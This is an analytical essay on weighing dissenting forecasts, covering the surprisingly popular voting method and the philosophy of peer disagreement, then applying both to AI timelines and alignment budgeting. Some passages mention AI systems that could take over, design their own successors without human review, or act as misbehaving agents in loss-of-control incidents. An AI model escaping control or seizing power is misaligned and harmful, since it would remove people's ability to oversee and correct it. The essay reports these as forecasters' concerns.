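Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a way to find a correct minority without track records, which are no help when a question comes up only once. They ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of what share of other people will give each answer. They then choose the answer that proves more popular than people predicted.

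One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, because they knew only that it is a large and historic city, and they expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no mostly knew that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also expected most people to say yes. Fewer people said yes than predicted, which made "no", the correct answer, the *surprisingly popular* one. Asking people how confident they were would not have helped, since both groups were about equally confident.

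The paper explains the logic with a biased coin. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. People know these two percentages but not which case is real, so their predictions of the yes vote average somewhere between the two. The actual yes vote is 60%, lower than predicted, so the method picks "no". The majority vote can't settle the question because most people say yes in both cases.

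Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It did best on state capitals, where it made 48% fewer. It also helped with art, where most people assume an unfamiliar picture is cheap. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of a professional panel did so only 10% of the time.

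The method has several problems when applied to timelines. In the ten-person example, everyone thinks arrival is less likely than not, so a yes-or-no vote on whether it will happen would be unanimous. The organizer could instead ask whether the chance is above 20%, and nine would say yes. The dissenter's "no" would then win if the group had predicted 95% "yes" votes and lose if it had predicted 85%. With so few people, the result depends on small differences in how they guess their colleagues will vote.

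A minority answer can also be surprisingly popular for reasons other than knowledge. If junior researchers keep their doubts quiet to protect their jobs, their colleagues will underestimate the number of doubters, and doubt will be surprisingly popular in an anonymous vote whether or not it is justified. But if everyone has just read a survey of the field's opinions, they will predict the vote accurately, and no answer will be surprisingly popular.

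Researchers can check whether such effects spoil the method on questions about state capitals, because they can look up the answers, but nobody can do this for a forecast about 2045. Prelec and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method gives answers to questions nobody can verify. But they also warn that the best answer given the available evidence may be wrong if the evidence is incomplete. In September 1933, a vote among physicists could have revealed what they knew about proton beams, but hardly any of them had thought of a neutron chain reaction.

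### Equals who disagree

The philosophy paper *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) defends the *equal weight view*, which holds that when you and a peer disagree, you should give your peer's conclusion as much weight as your own. A peer on a question is someone who you thought, before working through it, would be as likely as you to be mistaken if the two of you disagreed.

Elga's main argument is about two friends who judge a long series of horse races without ever learning the results. Suppose one friend was entitled to be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed. After a hundred disagreements, that friend could conclude that the other had been wrong in about seventy of them and was a much worse judge. This conclusion is absurd, because the friend has learned only that they disagree.

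If all ten forecasters are peers, the dissenter should get one tenth of the weight, which gives the pooled forecasts of 36.5% and 34%. Elga notes that equal weighting would need adjusting if some peers had not reached their conclusions independently, and using the effective number of voices makes that adjustment. He also accepts that one person's careful judgment should get only a hundredth of the weight when there are 99 independent peers.

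The dissenter should revise their forecast too. But if they go from 5% to 36.5% and the organizer then averages the ten forecasts again, the result is almost 40%, and the dissenter's warning has almost no effect on it. Panels should therefore pool the forecasts people made before they heard from each other.

Elga's view requires less of the majority than it seems to. He describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the care of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't count Beth as a peer on abortion, and Elga thinks she need not. The nine could likewise deny peer status to a dissenter who also disagrees with them about how intelligence works and what benchmarks measure. Elga acknowledges that people who follow this advice will defer most to those who already share their views on related matters. As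 a result, the majority may give the least weight to the dissenters whose errors are most independent of its own.

Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, rejects the equal weight view because it makes the reasonable response depend only on the distribution of opinions. If two people both reason badly, splitting the difference between them does not make the result reasonable. And if only one of them has read the evidence correctly, they are not in the same position, even if neither can tell. On Kelly's *total evidence view*, a reasonable response depends on the original evidence and on what others concluded from it. Kelly also thinks that the same evidence can justify slightly different probabilities, so two people who differ a little may both be right to keep their own.

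Kelly would have the nine examine the dissenter's argument, and no fixed weight can replace that. If the dissenter has noticed that the forecast of 40% leaves out five years for building factories, the nine should perhaps drop well below 22%. If the dissenter has made an error like that of Newcomb, who left speed out of his calculation about flying machines, they should stay near 40%. But people who have misjudged the evidence usually don't know it, so they will feel as entitled to stand firm as those who judged it correctly.

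Another problem for the equal weight view is that not everyone believes it, as Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*. Anyone who believes it and counts Kelly, one of its critics, as a peer should become less confident in it by the view's own rule.

Christensen (2014) argues in *Disagreement and Public Controversy* that people should decide how much to trust the other side on grounds independent of their own reasoning about the disputed question. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. If they have been right equally often in the past, neither can say, "The answer is $43, so you must have made the mistake." But someone at a music contest can discount the opinion of a performer's father, because parents overrate their children no matter who played better.

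The nine can therefore dismiss the dissenter for selling a competing technology or not knowing the field, but not on the grounds that 5% is obviously too low. They should apply the same test to themselves, since they may own shares in the company building the machine. Scores on calibration questions are ideal grounds for dismissing a forecaster because they don't depend on who is right about the date.

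Christensen requires people to give way to those who disagree only when they have strong independent reasons to think that the others are well informed and likely to have reasoned well. When there is no track record, he looks at training, command of the literature and intellectual honesty. If a dissenter meets these standards, their forecast deserves weight even if the nine find the argument unconvincing.

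He adds that in a dispute between large groups, it would be far-fetched to suppose that everyone on the other side is drunk, joking or not paying attention. Such explanations are more plausible for a lone dissenter, because one person can easily make an odd mistake that nine people would not all make separately. But nine people who share a model can all be wrong because of a single mistake in it, and someone who does not use the model is most likely to find that mistake.

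## What dissenting forecasts should change in alignment strategy

Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what the people responsible for them intend. People who fund this work have to choose between projects that produce results within a year and projects that take ten years, while forecasters disagree about how much time is left. Funders who pool the forecasts into one probability still have to decide how to divide the money.

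### From a probability to a budget

Suppose a funder considers two scenarios. In the short one, AI that can replace human researchers arrives within a few years, and in the long one it takes decades. Let *p* be the probability of the short scenario and *x* the share of effort that prepares for it. Assume that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of effort adds the same benefit. If effort is worth *a* in the short scenario and *b* in the long one, the expected benefit is

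*pa* ln(*x*) + (1 − *p*)*b* ln(1 − *x*).

At the best split, moving a little effort in either direction gains nothing. This happens when *pa*/*x* = (1 − *p*)*b*/(1 − *x*), which gives

*x* = *pa*/(*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If *p* is 60% and effort is worth the same in both scenarios, the short scenario should get 60% of the effort. If a dissenter brings *p* down to 45%, that share should fall to 45% too. But effort may be worth more in the short scenario, for example because few people are working on the problem yet. If it is worth twice as much there, the shares become 75% and 62%. A funder who accepts the dissenter's forecast should then still spend most of the money on the short scenario, even though the dissenter thinks it less likely.

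Mistakes in the split do fairly little harm under this formula. If both scenarios are given equal value, a funder who spends 60% on the short scenario when the right figure is 45% loses the equivalent of 4.5% of the budget. The assumption about returns matters more. If each extra dollar did as much good as the last, the funder should put everything into the likelier scenario, and the same dissent would move the entire budget.

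### The revisions of November 2026

In early November 2026 METR, which tests AI models, published a report estimating that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the AI Futures Project, calculated from these estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress 1.7 times. Even in their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines were only slightly shorter and that they felt "somewhat more confident".

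The November update reports that all its forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They define it as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI researchers. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

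They reached these dates in several ways. A straight-line projection of the recent trend in AI's research judgment gives the second half of 2027, even if AI doesn't speed up research any further. A projection of how much more productive AI company staff say they have become gives mid-2028. They also kept only the simulated futures from their existing model that matched METR's estimate, and in half of those the superhuman researcher arrives by February 2027. This last method is the least convincing, because it relies on a model that had given the observed speed-up less than a 4% chance. They say they don't yet know why the model was wrong.

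Much also depends on how accurate METR's figure is. METR said it would not be surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times, the figure Lifland and colleagues used for May. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence, shortly before selling shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, though none of this shows that it is wrong.

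Others shortened their timelines too. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that some experts now think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Paul Christiano, the skeptic in the Olympiad bet, now thinks that AIs could take over within six to 12 months, and has called for a pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, treats Christiano's new forecast and the AI Futures update as reactions to METR's report. If so, the two forecasts share much of their evidence, and anyone pooling them should count them as fewer than two independent forecasts.

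Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when no such researcher appears in 2027.

### Three slower views

The best-known case for slower change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, which they also call normal technologies, but they expect its effects to arrive slowly. In slides based on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan describes four stages that each take time: inventing a method, building products with it, early adoption of those products, and changes in how people live and work. On policy, *AI as Normal Technology* favors making society resilient over keeping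 advanced AI in a few hands, because concentrating control also concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

In July 2026, Narayanan told machine-learning researchers in Seoul that this framework was correct unless a discontinuity occurred, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). He added that he was not very worried about it.

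In September, Anthropic published a chart showing how much of its research AI did at each of several levels of automation. Lifland and colleagues extended the trend and arrived at late 2027 for a superhuman researcher. Narayanan saw no sign in the same chart that one was close. He argued that companies can hand tasks to AI without automating the whole process, and can automate the process without making faster progress. In his account, many software teams already used AI to write nearly all their code but released products only moderately faster and still needed engineers. He expects people to keep the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to specify.

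METR's report, which came out about two months later, challenges only part of this argument. METR estimated the speed of progress itself, but faster progress under human direction is not yet self-improvement without people, and in September the top level of Anthropic's chart, full autonomy on a task, was still at 0%.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also assess their own record in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They admit that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. But they say their "continuity hypothesis" held up, because people noticed misbehaving AI agents while the agents were still far from causing serious harm.

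Ege Erdil is the usual example of someone with long timelines, but his forecast has moved earlier since 2023, according to Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. Ord gives Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work as 2045, about two decades away. That figure may be out of date, because Ord was writing in March 2026, before the year's mathematical results and METR's report. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) found that every forecaster in its comparison who revised a date between January and April 2026 chose an earlier one.

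In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord proposes planning over a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. His median date for AI that could take over the world and is doubling the rate of scientific progress was 2038, and his 80% range ran from three to a hundred years. He gives such a wide range because well-informed people disagree and many of them are individually unsure. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next one, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. By these estimates, a planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

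The November revisions weaken Ord's numbers more than his argument. Lifland and colleagues put the probability of one event before 2028 at 35% to 65%, so even they leave a large chance that it comes later. But a broad forecast can still have most of its probability in the next few years, and it does not justify treating every date alike.

### Is preparing too late worse than preparing too early?

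Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could come before most institutions are prepared. Many people conclude that it is better to prepare too early than to be caught unprepared, which would do much more harm. Suppose preparing uses 1 unit of resources, being caught unprepared means a loss of 20, and preparing would prevent half of that loss. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of early arrival is above 10%, so a dissenter who lowers the estimate from 60% to 45% does not change the decision.

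This argument can easily justify too much. If the loss is 1,000 times the cost of preparing, and preparing still halves the loss, the threshold falls to 0.2%, and almost any frightening story would justify acting. The cost of preparing therefore needs to be estimated as carefully as the disaster, and the estimate should include what happens if the warning is premature.

A false alarm can also damage a funder's credibility. Suppose a loud warning with a date has a 50% chance of leading people to prevent a disaster, but a false alarm halves that chance for the next warning. If the funder stays quiet now, the later warning keeps its full 50% chance, but nothing helps in the short-timeline scenario. Under these assumptions, the funder should give the warning now only if the probability of the short-timeline scenario is above one third. A dissenter who lowers that probability from 60% to 45% doesn't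 change the decision, but one who lowers it to 25% does.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Many journalists had reported the year as a firm prediction, and Ord expected a backlash when it passed. The AI Futures authors have since forecast that a superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027, so critics will have a fairer complaint if it doesn't. But the forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, so if companies do slow down, nobody will be able to say whether it was right, much as nobody could test the fusion schedules that depended on money Congress never provided.

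People can avoid much of this harm by giving probabilities and saying what they would do in either case. A statement like "There is a 40% chance by 2028, and this plan is worth carrying out even if the chance is 15%" will attract less attention, but it will still be defensible in 2029 if the event hasn't happened.

Less work is wasted if work for the short scenario is also useful in the long one. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* expects this in most areas, and thinks that work aimed at long timelines is less useful if timelines turn out to be short. If a fraction *t* of the short-scenario work carries over and effort is worth the same in both scenarios, the best share of effort for the short one is *p*/(1 − *t*), up to 100%. If a quarter carries over, the 60% share rises to 80% and the 45% share rises to 60%.

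The commenter takes seriously, but doesn't currently accept, the counterargument that perhaps much of the work should aim to make the future good, not just avoid disaster, and that such work may achieve more if timelines are long. The claim about transfer is an opinion rather than a measurement. Methods for supervising AI agents will probably stay useful, but a briefing about this year's models and the people now running the leading companies may be useless by 2035.

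Rushed policy is harder to undo. American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China slow Chinese AI at first, but they also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. Ord says the White House considered this risk when it drafted the rules, but was focused on short timelines. The restrictions may have helped if powerful AI arrives in 2028, but if it arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to catch up and may even be ahead.

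### Four decisions

How much a skeptic's forecast should change alignment strategy depends on how long a decision takes to produce results. Suppose a skeptic gives transformative AI a 5% chance of arriving each year and an enthusiast gives it 20%. The cumulative chance of arrival passes 50% in year 14 under the skeptic's forecast and in year 4 under the enthusiast's. Assume also, though this is a little too strict, that alignment work is useful only before transformative AI arrives.

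| | Doubter (5% a year) | Enthusiast (20% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a five-year project pays off in time | 77% | 33% |
| Working years left if training takes five years instead of one | 81% | 41% |
| Share of a fund to spend this year | 5% | 20% |

Suppose a research group must choose between a quick project that pays off after one year and a slow one that is worth twice as much but takes five. By the doubter's forecast, the slow project has an expected value of 1.55 and the quick one 0.95. By the enthusiast's, the slow project is worth 0.66 and the quick one 0.80. The slow project is the better choice when the yearly chance is below about 16%. If a skeptic persuades the group to lower its estimate from 20% to 12%, it should therefore put the slow project first, but a drop to 18% should not change its choice.

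Ord makes the same calculation for books, which he thinks need about five years to have an effect. He gave a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time, so a book would keep 80% of its value. If the November forecast of a 35% to 65% chance before 2028 is right, a new book would keep at most 65% of its value, and perhaps less than 35%.

A second outside estimate of how much AI speeds up research would be a good reason to revise the balance, especially if METR or someone else made it at another company and published the evidence. Suppose the funder gives the short scenario a 45% probability, and a high estimate has an 80% chance of appearing in that scenario and a 30% chance in the long one. A high estimate should then raise the 45% to 69%, and a low one should lower it to 19%. Writing these numbers down beforehand makes it harder to explain away the result.

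A skeptic's forecast should affect how long people train for alignment work more than how many people train. Someone who studies for five years before starting work, instead of one, loses 59% of the working years they could expect before AI arrives under the enthusiast's forecast, but only 19% under the skeptic's. Even a strong believer in short timelines can therefore support short courses for experienced engineers, while new doctoral programs make sense only if the skeptic is at least partly right.

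Long-term investments in people can grow a great deal. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance", and Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, though Ord's example is of a field that succeeded. If safety teams stop hiring beginners because AI does beginners' work better, long training programs should shrink, regardless of the forecasts.

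With logarithmic returns, and if unspent money is worthless once AI arrives, the best share of a fund to spend each year equals the yearly chance of arrival. The doubter would therefore spend 5% this year and the enthusiast 20%. A board that gives the two forecasts even odds should spend 8%, which is less than the 12.5% average of the two rates. This is because the doubter's forecast implies an average of 20 years to pay for and the enthusiast's implies five, so the board should plan for the average of 12.5 years and spend one year's share, or 8%. A credible skeptic should therefore have more influence on spending than the odds suggest.

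A board should not change its budget every time opinion moves. According to FutureSearch, forecasters generally moved toward earlier dates until 2025, toward later ones during 2025, and toward earlier ones again in early 2026. A charity that followed each swing would have hired, dismissed and rehired the same people. It would do better to review its budget once a year, and sooner only if an event the board named in advance occurs.

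Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* mentions a shortage of computing power that could arrive around 2028 and slow progress more than expected. If companies do run short of chips, a board should spend faster if AI keeps improving at the same speed and save more if progress slows sharply.

Laws take years to pass, so a legislature that waits for certainty will usually act too late. It can instead pass a law now and delay the strictest duties until a specified event occurs. Skeptics should then have little influence on whether to write the law, and much more on which duties start immediately. Requiring companies to report how much of their research AI performs is a small burden even if powerful AI is thirty years away. The burden of a long pause grows every month, so justifying one takes a much higher probability that powerful AI is near.

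The two camps are closer on policy than their forecast dates suggest. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow down, followed by an international agreement. Narayanan, who doubts that AI is near superintelligence, thinks closed-loop self-improvement is a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. He welcomed OpenAI's statement that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. The strict duties should therefore take effect when a company lets AI plan, run and approve the training of its successor and people no longer review the steps, a trigger both camps could accept.

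### Doubts about deployment and doubts about ability

Skeptics often support a late date by pointing out that new technology spreads slowly. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), Ajeya Cotra restates Narayanan's argument that the outside world limits how fast AI can progress. Self-driving cars, for example, have to encounter failures on real roads before they can learn from them, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

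This is a good reason to expect slow changes in employment, and a government planning for mass unemployment should take it seriously. It is a much weaker reason to postpone alignment work, because an AI that does research inside a laboratory needs no customers, and the company can use it as soon as it works. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes the same distinction between faster improvement of the models and the wider effects on society, which depend on adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan's admission that they neglected risks during development and testing is important because those risks would exist even if their argument about deployment were entirely right.

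Funders should ask a skeptic for two timelines, one for what AI can do inside a company and one for when it will spread outside. If the skeptic doubts only the second, they should leave their alignment research funding unchanged.

### What to ask a skeptic for

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is a good example of useful dissent. It predicts that Anthropic's forecast of very powerful AI by early 2027 will be clearly wrong by the middle of that year. It also describes what will probably happen instead. AI might about double the speed of research engineering at the leading companies, and would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day. Readers can therefore start to check this view before the deadline.

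*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, also from Redwood Research, revises a forecast in the other direction. It raises the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, after AI improved at large software tasks whose results are easy to check. A forecaster could accept that evidence and still be skeptical about early 2027.

Other skeptics' forecasts are harder to use. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* gives a date, but it adds that AGI "will still not be imminent" then, which nobody can grade. One of its reasons, that progress is slow and incremental, is easier to check. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, has risen two to three times as fast since September 2024 as it did before. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, by another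 skeptic, offers a fair test by predicting that the market for AI companions will at least double, but it also predicts that none of the "sci-fi Hollywood stuff" in *AI 2027* will come true, which can't be fairly tested.

A claim also needs a measure that can register unexpected progress. METR's "time horizon" is the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take human professionals, that AI completes half the time. Wiblin calls the chart of it perhaps the most-watched graph in AI. By July 2026 the best models had reached the top of the scale, which ended at roughly 12 to 24 hours because METR didn't have enough harder tasks. A skeptic who promises to reconsider when the measured horizon reaches a month may never have to. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* questions whether the idea makes sense for jobs of several weeks, since people can divide such a job among a team, which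 they can't do with an hour of debugging.

Anthropic's chart could provide a better test. Narayanan could state a probability that the top level of automation will still be below 5% at the end of 2028, and so could Lifland and colleagues. Someone other than Anthropic would have to measure it, because the company sets the levels and rates its own work.

Asking for such claims only helps if skeptics can admit a mistake without being humiliated. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* mocked people who expected very powerful AI before 2030, and in 2026 its author added a note at the top: "It looks like I was wrong!" Todd's comparison of recent forecasts found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI, so many others could have made the same admission. A funder who keeps consulting people who admit their mistakes will hear sooner when they next change their minds.
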